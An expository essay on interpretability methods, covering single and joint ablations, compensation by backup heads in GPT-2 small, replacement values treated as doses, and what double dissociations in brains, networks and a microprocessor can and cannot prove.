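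Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for redundant pairs of units in a handwritten-digit classifier small enough to make the search practical. The network had 94.6% accuracy and 20 units in its first hidden layer. They removed these units singly and in pairs, and reported that removing pairs did more damage than the sum of the single ablations. Removing one pair made the network misclassify more than half of the images of the digit 6, although it classified those images correctly when either unit was removed alone.

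This is good evidence that some pairs behave like $h_1$ and $h_2$, but weak evidence about how common such pairs are. The layer has 190 pairs, and Meyes and colleagues showed a few striking ones without giving an average over all of them.

Measuring accuracy can also make two units look redundant when their effects simply add, as in the second row of the table. Suppose the correct digit leads its nearest rival by 1.0 in score, and each of two ablations reduces the lead by 0.6. Neither ablation alone changes the answer, but together they do. Measuring the drop in score avoids this problem.

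Some of the units whose removal had little effect were probably unused. Ablating unit 6 lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 44.5 for unit 12. The input weights of unit 6 and three other units with small effects had hardly changed from their random starting values during training. Evidence other than ablation, such as these weights, can help to distinguish an unused neuron from a redundant one.

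Testing every pair of neurons soon becomes impractical. The LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied has 1,300 units, which form 844,350 pairs. Researchers found the six neurons that favour "an" among 86,016, which form about 3.7 billion pairs, and testing every pair would still not ablate all six together. Researchers therefore need a way to choose which neurons to ablate together.

### Compensation after an ablation

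The two-neuron network has static redundancy. Ablating $h_1$ leaves $h_2$ at 1, and the output does not change because one active neuron is enough to produce it. In compensation, or self-repair, another component changes its contribution *because of* the ablation. Its weights stay fixed but its inputs change, so only components later in the computation can compensate.

A small change to the example produces compensation. Put $h_2$ in a later layer, where $h_1$ inhibits it:

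$$h_2 = \text{ReLU}(c - h_1), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 + h_2$$

Here $c$ is another signal in the network, which is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise. With the concept present, the two networks give these values:

| | Static redundancy | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| $h_2$ in the intact network | 1 | 0 |
| $h_2$ after ablating $h_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Output after ablating $h_1$ | 1 | 1 |
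| Output after ablating $h_1$ and holding $h_2$ at its intact value | 1 | 0 |
| Output after ablating both | 0 | 0 |

A researcher cannot distinguish these networks using single or joint ablations alone. They must also record $h_2$ before and after the ablation, or block its response by holding it at its intact value. The compensating neuron is also very hard to find beforehand, because in the intact network it is 0 whether or not the concept is present. It therefore has no selectivity, and ablating it has no effect.

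*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) summarises the early reports of compensation in language models. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described it between layers of Chinchilla 7B and called it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda published the most systematic study of the period in 2024. They traced part of the effect to a few late neurons that normally counteract an earlier attention head and do so less when it is removed. They traced another part to LayerNorm, which rescales the sum of all earlier components' outputs to a standard size before the next layer uses it. If an ablation shrinks that sum, LayerNorm scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda concluded that compensation was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

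### Finding backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-documented case of compensation involves attention heads, not neurons. It occurs when GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 heads, completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is "Anna". Wang and colleagues identified three "name mover" heads that promote this answer and eight backup heads that take over when the name movers are removed.

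Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, tested whether a general method could find the eight backups. The researcher first names a primary set $S$, here the three name movers. Each other head $u$ then gets the score

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\text{ablating } u \text{ after removing } S) \;-\; \mathcal{E}(\text{ablating } u \text{ in the intact model})$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ measures how far an ablation shifts the model's scores for possible next words, with more weight on words that the intact model finds likely. The compensating neuron $h_2$ above would score high, because ablating it does nothing at first and a great deal once $h_1$ is gone. A head that is equally important in both conditions scores zero. The method needs two ablations for each candidate, so its cost grows in proportion to the number of candidates. Gong and colleagues contrast it with Neuron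 Shapley, a 2020 method by Ghorbani and Zou that averages a neuron's effect over many removed sets instead of asking about one.

With three heads removed, the ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. Ranking heads by ablating each one alone in the intact model achieved only 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Only four of the eight backups were among the top eight heads in the first ranking, however. The 94% figure also depended on which heads were removed, falling to about 40% when Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three that did similar damage.

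Wang and colleagues had identified the backup heads partly by removing the name movers, so using those heads as the reference could be circular. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference list of five heads using only measurements on the intact model. Their method scored 98% on this list, compared with 44% for single ablation.

They also measured how the heads' contributions change. The table gives each group's direct contribution to the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The groups' contributions don't add up to the last row because other parts of the model contribute too.

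| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

Removing heads that had contributed 2.52 to the logit difference in favour of the right name lowered it by only 0.28. The documented backup heads made up 1.11 of the loss. The other heads made up 1.17, as their contribution changed from negative to positive. The documented backups therefore account for only about half of the compensation, even in the case they are best known for.

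Joint ablation produces the pattern expected from redundancy. Ablating the name movers and backups one at a time gives drops in logit difference that add up to 0.67, but ablating all eleven together gives a drop of 1.30. For random sets of eleven heads, the joint drop roughly equals the sum of the single-head drops. These drops are measured in logit difference, so they avoid the threshold problem with accuracy.

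To test whether the backups' response preserves the answer, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups at their intact outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Holding eight random heads instead lowered it by 0.27 on average, but this varied widely between samples of prompts. The response therefore seems to matter, though the margin over random heads is not large. A large drop on this test also doesn't show that the heads being held are backups. When they held eight heads chosen because they tend to be active together with the name movers, the logit difference fell by 1.97, but only three of those heads were documented backups.

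Fixing LayerNorm's scaling factors at their values from the intact model preserved about 80% of the growth in the backups' ablation effects, which ruled out LayerNorm as the main explanation for that growth.

It is less clear how far the method extends. Gong and colleagues compared its scores with how much repair each head actually carried, for four kinds of primary set. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.12. They also ran the method on groups of feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 small, but only to check that it could be applied there. The procedure could also be used on single neurons, provided the researcher already has a primary set to remove. However, the experiment doesn't show whether single neurons have backups as clear as these heads do.

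### Replacement values outside the normal range

An ablation can also mislead by replacing the activation with a value that the later layers never normally receive. If the dog neuron from the first section is always near 6 or near 2, both zero and its average of 4 are such values.

The problem gets worse when an experimenter ablates several neurons. Suppose one neuron is active for singular subjects and another for plural ones, and exactly one of them is active in any sentence. Setting both to zero represents the subject as neither singular nor plural, while setting both to their averages represents it as half of each. Neither combination occurred in training, so the resulting errors may have little to do with how the network normally uses the two neurons.

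Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking of heads with four replacement values and found that the choice affected the results. When they ablated single heads in the intact model, a backup outranked another head 60% of the time with zero, 75% with the average, 69% with an activation drawn from a random prompt and position, and 70% with random noise of matching mean and spread. Their own method varied less, between 94% and 97%, perhaps because it compares two ablations of the same head with the same value, which cancels some of the distortion.

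### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues put all replacement values on a single scale. Take an input $x$ and its counterfactual $x'$. Let $a(x)$ and $a(x')$ be the neuron's activations, $m$ their midpoint and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Replacing the activation with $v$ then amounts to a dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

The dose is +1 if the neuron keeps its original value and −1 if it takes the counterfactual one. At 0 it sits halfway between them and favours neither. For the dog neuron, with the matched pictures at exactly 6 and 2, the doses are:

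| Replacement value | Dose on a dog picture | Dose on a picture without a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual value (2 or 6) | −1 | −1 |
| Average, half the pictures with dogs (4) | 0 | 0 |
| Average, 90% with dogs (5.6) | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Zero | −2 | +2 |

Suppose a neuron responds to dogs, and its usual activation on pictures without a dog is above zero. Zero ablation then overshoots on dog pictures by pushing the activation below that usual level, and on pictures without a dog it strengthens the signal that there is no dog. An experimenter who uses a fixed replacement value such as zero doesn't choose how much the activation changes, and the amount differs between inputs. If the neuron responds to several concepts, the same replacement also changes the signal for each concept by a different amount.

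In practice, doses vary widely. Average ablation of one GPT-2 name mover had a median dose close to 0, but the dose was outside the normal range from −1 to +1 for 40% of prompt pairs. For another name mover, the figure was 8%. In larger models, Ahmad and colleagues found average ablations with doses as large as 5.1, because dividing by $\Delta$ inflates the dose when a neuron barely distinguishes the two inputs. Zero is sometimes a good choice. It probably was for the singular unit in the LSTM, where it amounted to a dose of about −1. Constants also send later layers the same signal whatever the input contains, so they can remove information about the concept but can't reverse it. Tests of sufficiency therefore copy values from one run into another instead.

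Ahmad and colleagues use this scale to argue that much apparent self-repair is not a reaction to damage. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the logit difference, and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of whatever the first one adds. Together they contribute 3. Ablating the first neuron removes its 5, but the later neuron also stops subtracting 2, so the logit difference falls by only 3. The later neuron follows the same rule before and after the ablation, but a researcher who expected a drop of 5 would report that it had repaired 2. The drop of 3 correctly measures the first neuron's effect on the output, since that effect includes causing the later neuron to subtract 2.

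They tested this on four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged statements as true or false, and each statement had a partner that differed only in the asserted fact. In Llama-3-8B one neuron, and in each of the other models two neurons, carried much of the judgement. Giving these core neurons their partner values removed between 53% and 57% of the margin between the right and wrong answers. Ahmad and colleagues then set the core neurons to a series of doses. At each dose they measured the contribution $E_r$ of a later component $r$ by swapping its activation for the one it has on the partner statement. Within the normal range, the results roughly followed a straight line:

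$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how the component responds to the core neurons. Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight if its slope is negative, meaning that it contributes more to the right answer as the core signal weakens. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, neuron 7088 in layer 38 lowered the margin on true statements by 1.42 in the intact model but raised it by 0.47 when the core neurons took their counterfactual values.

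All the core components and 54 of the 81 later components are single feed-forward neurons. Of those 54 neurons, 49 had a reliable slope, which was negative for 35. Most of the effects are tiny, however. The median slope among the 49 neurons was about 0.03, while the margin averaged between about 4 and 9, depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues chose the later components because their output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights is weak evidence about neurons in general.

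With fixed weights, an ablation doesn't change the function that any component computes, including the backup neuron $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(c - h_1)$. A component with a negative slope also changes its contribution after the ablation, so it counts as compensating in the sense used here. The experiment can determine the shape of the response. An emergency backup would stay flat until the core signal had nearly gone and then jump, while a component that always opposes the core signal would respond in proportion to every small change.

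The evidence favours a graded response. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the results at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the results at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Curved fits predicted these points considerably better, so the straight line is only an approximation, and it fails beyond −1, where the response levels off. Gong and colleagues' own data also support a graded response. When they weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter, the size of the backups' output rose almost evenly, to 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and 1.15 times its original value.

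The weights also partly predict the strength of the response. The more closely a core neuron's output weights align with a later component's input weights, the steeper the slope tends to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. Researchers could use this alignment to list likely compensators before ablating anything, although it doesn't show whether a component will oppose or reinforce the core neuron.

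The main test used one task with a one-word answer, but Ahmad and colleagues also tried the names task in GPT-2 small. Of the ten heads they could test, seven followed the line, all with negative slopes. The head with by far the steepest slope suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict. It isn't one of the eight documented backup heads, and its reduced suppression probably explains much of the 1.17 that Gong and colleagues found among the other heads.

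Ahmad and colleagues accept that some components may be inactive in the intact model and switch on only after an ablation. Head 6 in layer 10 may be one. Gong and colleagues present it as a typical dormant backup because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed three name movers. Ahmad and colleagues could not distinguish its slope from zero, but they altered only two name movers, and all ten heads had reliable slopes when they measured contributions as they had for the true-or-false task. Running both procedures on this head with the same name movers and doses would show whether it switches on or responds too weakly to detect.

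## What a double dissociation can and cannot prove

Researchers distinguish a specific deficit from general damage by testing at least two tasks and looking for a double dissociation, in which ablating one neuron impairs task A more than task B and ablating another impairs B more than A. Psychologists developed this method to study patients with brain damage and argued for decades about what it proves. Most of their arguments apply directly to neurons in artificial networks.

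### Patients with opposite deficits

*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces the modern definition to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. In 1955 Teuber discussed the finding that damage to both temporal lobes makes it hard to tell things apart by sight. He argued that if a patient with this damage could still tell things apart by touch, this might only mean that the visual task was more vulnerable to the damage. Better evidence would come from a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who had trouble with touch but not with sight.

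A well-known early example involves two patients with memory impairments. In the 1960s the dominant theory was that information enters long-term memory through short-term memory, so long-term memory needs everything short-term memory needs, plus something extra. After surgery on his temporal lobes, patient HM could repeat six digits but could not form new long-term memories. This fits the theory, since he might have lost only the extra part. Patient KF, who had a severe head injury, had the opposite problem. Given two digits, he could recall only the first, yet he committed new material to long-term memory normally. When the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice first heard of the case, he replied that it was "theoretically impossible". KF's results moved opinion towards models with another route into long-term memory.

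### When one task is merely harder

Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, use a damaged knee to illustrate the weakness of a single dissociation. Someone with a bad knee may be able to walk normally but not run. This doesn't show that the knee plays no part in walking, because running demands more of it.

The same thing can happen in a language model. Here are invented results for a network that reads words aloud:

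| | Frequent words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 99% | 97% |
| One neuron ablated | 96% | 58% |

The network may get rare words right by a smaller margin, as in the example of hostels and lighthouses. This could make the neuron look like a specialist in rare words even if it isn't one. The intact network's accuracy is near 100% on both tasks, so it doesn't show whether one is more fragile.

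Shallice analysed this problem in his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*. Suppose both tasks depend on a single resource $r$, such as the number of working neurons in a pool that both tasks use. Let $A(r)$ and $B(r)$ be performance on the two tasks, and suppose that neither ever falls as $r$ rises. Two lesions leave amounts $r_1$ and $r_2$ of the resource. Label them so that $r_1 \le r_2$. Then

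$$A(r_1) \le A(r_2) \quad \text{and} \quad B(r_1) \le B(r_2)$$

If tasks A and B depend only on a single resource, and losing more of it never improves performance on either, then the lesion that leaves less of the resource is at least as harmful on both tasks. So one lesion cannot be worse for A while the other is worse for B. If an experimenter finds this crossed pattern, the tasks do not both depend on one such resource alone.

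The proof compares the two lesions on the same task. The usual definition compares the two tasks after the same lesion, which is not enough. Suppose task A holds up under mild damage and then collapses, while task B declines steadily:

| | Resource left | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild lesion | 70% | 95% | 70% |
| Severe lesion | 20% | 5% | 20% |

The mild lesion impairs B more than A, and the severe lesion impairs A more than B. This meets the usual definition of a double dissociation, yet a single resource used by both tasks explains all four impairments. The severe lesion impairs both tasks more than the mild one does, so the pattern isn't crossed.

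Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), obtained this kind of reversal in a trained network with a single layer of 100 hidden units. The network learned 200 regular items, which followed a simple rule, and 20 irregular ones. When the irregular items were about 30 times as frequent, light damage mostly destroyed the regular items and heavy damage mostly destroyed the irregular ones. An experimenter who compared a lightly damaged copy with a heavily damaged one could have mistaken this for evidence of two systems.

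The crossed differences also have to be larger than measurement error. Davies points out that even when each patient is normal on one task and impaired on the other, the differences between the patients may not be statistically significant, because all four scores can lie near the boundary of the normal range.

The assumption that more of the resource never hurts can also fail. A network could choose between "is" and "are" using a single number, with higher values favouring "are". Raising the number would help with plural subjects and hurt with singular ones. Ablating a neuron that raises it would therefore impair plural sentences, and ablating one that lowers it would impair singular sentences. These crossed deficits would appear even though the network makes both decisions with the same number. The deficits from ablating units 776 and 988 in the LSTM have this form, so on their own they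 don't show that the network handles singular and plural subjects separately. Tasks that require opposite answers to the same question are a poor choice for a double dissociation.

### Three neurons that serve both tasks

Even when the crossed pattern does rule out a single resource, it doesn't follow that each task has its own neurons. Suppose three neurons contribute 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to task A, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to task B. Performance on each task is the sum of the contributions that remain:

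| Neuron ablated | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Neuron 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Ablating neuron 1 damages task A more than ablating neuron 3 does, and ablating neuron 3 damages task B more. This is a crossed double dissociation, even though every neuron contributes to both tasks. The proof doesn't apply, because the effect of a lesion depends on *which* neuron is missing, not just on how much is missing. In a network like this one, where contributions add up, the crossed pattern means only that A relies more on neuron 1 than on neuron 3, and the reverse is true of B.

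Measuring accuracy can make the result look much cleaner than it is. Suppose the network answers correctly whenever the remaining sum is at least 0.6. Ablating neuron 1 then makes it fail task A completely and pass task B, and ablating neuron 3 does the reverse. Ablating neuron 2 doesn't affect accuracy on either task. The experimenter would report an A neuron, a B neuron and an irrelevant neuron, even though neuron 2 contributes more to A than neuron 3 does and more to B than neuron 1 does.

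Shallice gave an example of a double dissociation in a system without separate parts. One patient is blind in a region 15 degrees from the centre of gaze but sees perfectly at 9 degrees, and another has the reverse problem. The cells that handle the two regions belong to one continuous map of the visual field, so it would make little sense to call them separate systems.

### Plaut's reading network

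Bullinaria reports opposite deficits in two patients with reading disorders. Patient PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones, while patient CAV read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones, though the percentages come from different studies. These deficits don't prove that the two kinds of word depend on separate systems, although they seem to suggest it. In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), David Plaut showed that damage to a network without separate components for concrete and abstract words can also produce opposite deficits.

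He used a network he had built with Shallice, which pronounces written words by way of their meanings. Plaut and Shallice (1991) describe an early version of the simulations in *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia*. They trained the network on 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, in pairs that differ by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact". The network represented meanings with 98 features, of which concrete words had 18.2 on average and abstract words 4.7. After training, the intact network read all 40 words correctly.

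The letters of a word first activate a rough version of its meaning through a direct pathway with ten intermediate units. A loop through ten "clean-up" units then corrects the meaning over several steps. Concrete and abstract words both use both pathways, but abstract words have few features to engage the clean-up loop, so they depend more on the direct pathway being accurate.

Plaut and Shallice removed random connections, with 50 different lesions for each location and severity. Damage to the direct pathway impaired abstract words more, because the clean-up loop could repair many of the concrete ones. Severe damage to the loop impaired concrete words more, because the direct pathway could still handle many abstract words without it. Davies reports that Plaut showed the two patterns by removing 20% of the connections from the letters to the intermediate units, which severely impaired abstract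 words, and 70% of those from the meaning units to the clean-up units, which impaired concrete words more.

Bullinaria objects that this is mostly a dispute about the word "module". The two pathways do contribute to different degrees to the two kinds of word, so anyone who calls them modules can say that the dissociation found them. This seems right, but it also shows how the inference goes wrong. The lesions revealed a real difference between the pathways, which is that one drafts a meaning and the other corrects it. A researcher who named them after the tasks would have wrongly called them the abstract-word pathway and the concrete-word pathway.

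Individual lesions were less predictable than the averages. According to Malharin and colleagues, random damage to *either* pathway in Plaut's network could produce either deficit. They tested a simpler network that maps letters directly to 113 features of meaning, with connections among the features but no intermediate or clean-up units. They made 100 copies and randomly removed 10% to 80% of the connections. When they damaged the connections from letters to meaning, most copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the features produced only the concrete-word deficit.

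Malharin and colleagues counted a copy as more impaired on one kind of word if its error was even slightly larger for that kind. They also compared tasks within each copy, so their result is weaker than the crossed pattern. The result is better evidence that individual lesions vary than that a single set of connections can produce strong opposite deficits.

Bullinaria obtained a crossed pattern in a network without distinct pathways. To get it, he had to balance the frequency and regularity of the items and compare carefully chosen amounts of two kinds of damage, removing units and removing connections. He also warns that single units in small networks can contribute so much to the output that they act as modules. Some published double dissociations disappeared when researchers repeated the simulations with more units.

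### Evidence or proof

Dunn and Kirsner's *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003) drew replies in the same issue of *Cortex*. Bullinaria credits Dunn and Kirsner with showing in 1988 that a double dissociation doesn't in general justify inferring separate modules. They also proposed a stronger pattern, the reversed association, in which performance on the two tasks rises together between some conditions and moves in opposite directions between others. Kadlec and van Rooij, in their reply, accept that this pattern is enough to infer at least two underlying processes.

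A reversed association requires performance on two tasks to rise together in one comparison and move in opposite directions in another. The network that chooses between "is" and "are" doesn't meet this requirement, because one number drives its two tasks in opposite directions and performance on them never rises together. The three-neuron network does, since performance on both tasks is better in the intact network than with neuron 1 ablated, but moves in opposite directions between ablating neuron 1 and ablating neuron 3. The reversed association therefore correctly rules out a single quantity behind both tasks. It implies at least two processes, but not a separate process for each task, and all three neurons in this network serve both.

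Chater concluded that double dissociation isn't reliable as a general method for uncovering the structure of the mind. He wanted researchers to judge each case on its merits, alongside other evidence. In his view, even a single dissociation can be valuable if a specific theory has trouble explaining it. For example, a patient who reads real words well but can't read invented ones is a problem for some network models of reading.

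Davies defends double dissociation by lowering what it has to achieve. Teuber had called it "what is needed for conclusive proof", but no finding in an empirical science entails the theory that explains it. Researchers infer the best available explanation, and a double dissociation can favour one explanation over another without excluding every alternative. If $T_2$ is a theory with two separate routes, $T_1$ a theory with one, and $D$ the double dissociation, Bayes' theorem gives

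$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid D)}{P(T_1 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T_2)}{P(D \mid T_1)} \times \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}$$

A double dissociation supports two routes if it is more probable with two routes than with one. The simulations show that a single route can produce this result, but that removes the support only if a single route produces it at least as often as two routes do.

Davies draws on an experiment by Plunkett and Bandelow (2006) for an estimate of how often two randomly damaged networks form a double dissociation. Plunkett and Bandelow trained a single-route network to form plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. They counted performance as intact at 95% or more of its original level and as impaired at 50% or less. By this standard, 126 copies had lost the irregular verbs and kept the regular ones, and one copy had the reverse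 pattern. Pairing that copy with each of the 126 gives 126 double dissociations out of about 94 million possible pairs, or about 1.3 in a million.

This figure strongly supports the traditional inference only if nobody chose the lesions for their effects. A researcher who searches all 13,720 copies for the best opposite pair will find one. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, an earlier paper on this kind of network, describes such dissociations as the expected tails of a bell curve. Studies that scan thousands of neurons for the cleanest pair have the same problem. Testing the chosen pair on new sentences doesn't solve it, because the lesions do have those effects in that network. The researcher needs to report how often other neurons, or random groups of the same size, produce equally strong deficits in each direction.

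The formula also requires $P(D \mid T_2)$, which Davies suggests estimating by applying the same kind of damage to a network with two separately trained routes. Separate routes don't guarantee a double dissociation in patients, because the routes may lie so close together in the brain that no injury damages only one. An experimenter who can ablate any neuron in a network avoids this difficulty.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

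Conclusions from lesions are hard to check because the brain's true organisation is unknown. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied neuroscience methods to a device that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor with 3,510 transistors found in early home computers such as the Apple I. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as behaviours. They then removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

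Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some of these stopped only *Donkey Kong* and others only *Space Invaders*, which is a very clean double dissociation. The processor is deterministic and cannot adapt to damage, so noise and relearning can't explain the result.

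The processor's transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program can use. Disabling a transistor stops one game and not another because of the operations those games happen to need while starting up, so it would be wrong to conclude that the processor contains a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording expected that these deficits would not generalise to other games. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* had similarly concluded, from lesions to a simple electrical system, that double dissociations in a modular system typically don't reveal its modules.

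Even with added evidence of selectivity, a double dissociation may not show what a component represents. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of the five they displayed had a direct role in setting that brightness. They suspected the relation came from differences between stages of the game. A transistor could therefore be selective for something in a game and necessary for that game without representing anything about it.

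A hypothetical example shows what has gone wrong. The processor stores numbers in eight binary digits, the leftmost worth 128. Suppose removing one transistor prevents the adder from carrying a 1 into that digit. The processor still adds 20 + 30 correctly, but it gives 22 instead of 150 for 100 + 50. If *Donkey Kong* is the only game that needs such a carry to start, removing the transistor stops only that game. The transistor is therefore necessary for *Donkey Kong*, even though its role is to carry a 1 during addition.

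Showing that a neuron is needed for task A likewise doesn't show that it encodes concept A. A task requires many operations, and a double dissociation shows at most that two tasks depend to different degrees on whatever the ablated neurons do. Suppose ablating one neuron impairs naming animals but not vehicles, and ablating another does the reverse. The same result would occur if the "animal neuron" responded to something that usually accompanies animals, just as the bed unit might respond to crumpled fabric, or if it raised the score of animal words regardless of what the picture contains.

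Jonas and Kording suggest that their lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single mathematical operation. For the invented transistor, a researcher could write two programs that differ only in whether the pairs of numbers they add need the carry. If disabling the transistor breaks only the sums that need the carry, the game is no longer a plausible description of the transistor's role. For the animal neuron, comparing photographs with copies that have the animals edited out would serve the same purpose.

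The researcher should also vary everything except the concept. If the neuron encodes the presence of an animal, ablating it should impair naming animals, counting them, and answering yes-or-no questions about them, at least where the network uses the same neuron for those tasks. Ablation should not impair tasks of similar difficulty that don't depend on animals. This is a much stronger test than adding a second unrelated task, because ablating a neuron that only promotes animal words would not impair the yes-or-no answers.

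The errors can provide even better evidence. A missing carry makes the affected sums too small by exactly 128, which general damage would be unlikely to do. If the researcher forces the carry on when it should be off, 20 + 30 should come out as 178. To test sufficiency in the same way for the animal neuron, the researcher can force it on for a picture of an empty field and ask naming, counting and yes-or-no questions.

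## Double dissociation experiments in language models

Most researchers who look for double dissociations in language models ablate hundreds or thousands of units together. Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, used a network small enough that they could ablate its units one at a time.

### Repeating real and invented words

Many psychologists think people repeat words by two routes. One retrieves known words from long-term memory. The other converts sounds into speech piece by piece, and is the only route that works for unfamiliar words. Some of the evidence comes from patients with opposite patterns of error.

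Dager and colleagues trained an LSTM to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words, each written as a sequence of speech sounds. One half of the network takes in the sounds and the other half reproduces them. They tested the network on 800 real words and 400 invented ones, such as "quab". It correctly repeated all the real words and 97.25% of the invented ones.

They then set hidden units to zero one at a time, which gave 128 damaged networks, and plotted each network's errors on real words against its errors on invented words. If some units had served one route and some the other, the points should have fallen on both sides of the diagonal. All the points fell close to it, on the side with more errors on invented words. This is at most a single dissociation, and even that is doubtful, because the intact network already had an error rate of 2.75% on invented words and zero on real ones,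 so it started on that side of the diagonal.

Dager and colleagues point out that the result doesn't rule out two routes, because a route with redundant units could survive any single ablation. But they also tested whether damaged networks made more errors on rare words than on common ones, as they should if a store of known words were damaged. Word frequency did not significantly predict the errors of any damaged network. Training on this task may do little to produce a store of words, since copying the sounds in order works for every word, known or not.

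Ablating unit 49 did the most damage, raising the error rate to as much as 80% on both real and invented words. Without this unit, the network tended to stop too early, leaving the final "k" off "framework", for example, and it made more errors on longer words. Ten other networks, trained from different random starting points, each had a unit with the same effect. The errors suggest that unit 49 has the specific role of preventing the network from ending a word too soon. Comparing only real and invented words would have made its role seem more general.

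### Choosing units by their activity

Before ablating units in a large language model, researchers usually need a way to choose which ones. One method, the functional localizer, comes from brain imaging. Neuroscientists scan a person in two conditions that differ in the ability being studied, such as reading sentences and reading strings of non-words, and mark the regions that respond more in the first condition.

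AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same procedure to language models. They used 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. Their units were the entries of the vector that each transformer block (an attention layer plus a feed-forward layer) passes on to the next, so they were not neurons in the feed-forward sense. Llama-3-8B has 32 blocks with 4,096 entries each, or 131,072 units. They ranked the units by Welch's $t$,

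$$t = \frac{\bar a_S - \bar a_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/240 + s_N^2/240}}$$

where $\bar a_S$ and $\bar a_N$ are a unit's average activations on sentences and non-words, and $s_S^2$ and $s_N^2$ are the variances. The top 1%, about 1,311 units in this model, made up the "language network".

AlKhamissi and colleagues located language units in 18 models and reported ablations in ten. The intact Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", and it still did so after they ablated a random 1% of units. After they ablated the language units, it mostly repeated the word "fool". Ablating only 0.125% of units lowered scores on three language benchmarks by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random sets of the same size.

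The comparison with random sets shows that the localizer found units that matter, but not that those units are specific to language. The units did respond more to sentences than to equations or computer code, but AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a model without them can't understand its input, and so can't do any task given in words. In people, damage to the brain's language regions can leave arithmetic and reasoning largely intact, but these ablations could not produce the corresponding pattern in a language model.

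Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, suspect that the localizer instead picked out outlier units. Language models contain a few of these units, whose activations are up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even storing these values imprecisely can ruin a model. Hanna and colleagues argue that a method that looks for large differences in activation will tend to find outliers, and that setting them to zero would badly damage the model whatever their role.

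This objection is plausible, but large activations alone don't raise a unit's rank, because multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 multiplies both the numerator and denominator of $t$ by 20. To rank highly, an outlier would also have to distinguish sentences from non-words reliably. A direct test of the objection would compare the language units with control units that have equally large activations, rather than with random units.

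### Units for arithmetic and for theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried two other localizers from neuroscience. One compares hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and in people it picks out the "multiple demand" network, which is active in many kinds of difficult task. The other tests theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think, by comparing ten stories in which a character has a false belief with ten in which a photograph, map or sign is out of date. They found units specialised for demanding reasoning in three of ten models and units specialised for social inference in four.

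Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, using 11 language models and five vision-language models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They set 1% of block outputs to zero. For each localizer, they compared the top-ranked units with two controls: 15 random sets and the 1% of units with the lowest activation. The low-activation control tests whether the ranking identifies causal units.

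On three theory-of-mind benchmarks and three mathematical ones, ablating the top-ranked units did not reduce performance significantly more than ablating the low-activity or random units. On MATH, a collection of competition-style problems, ablating the low-activity units reduced performance significantly more than ablating either the top-ranked or the random ones.

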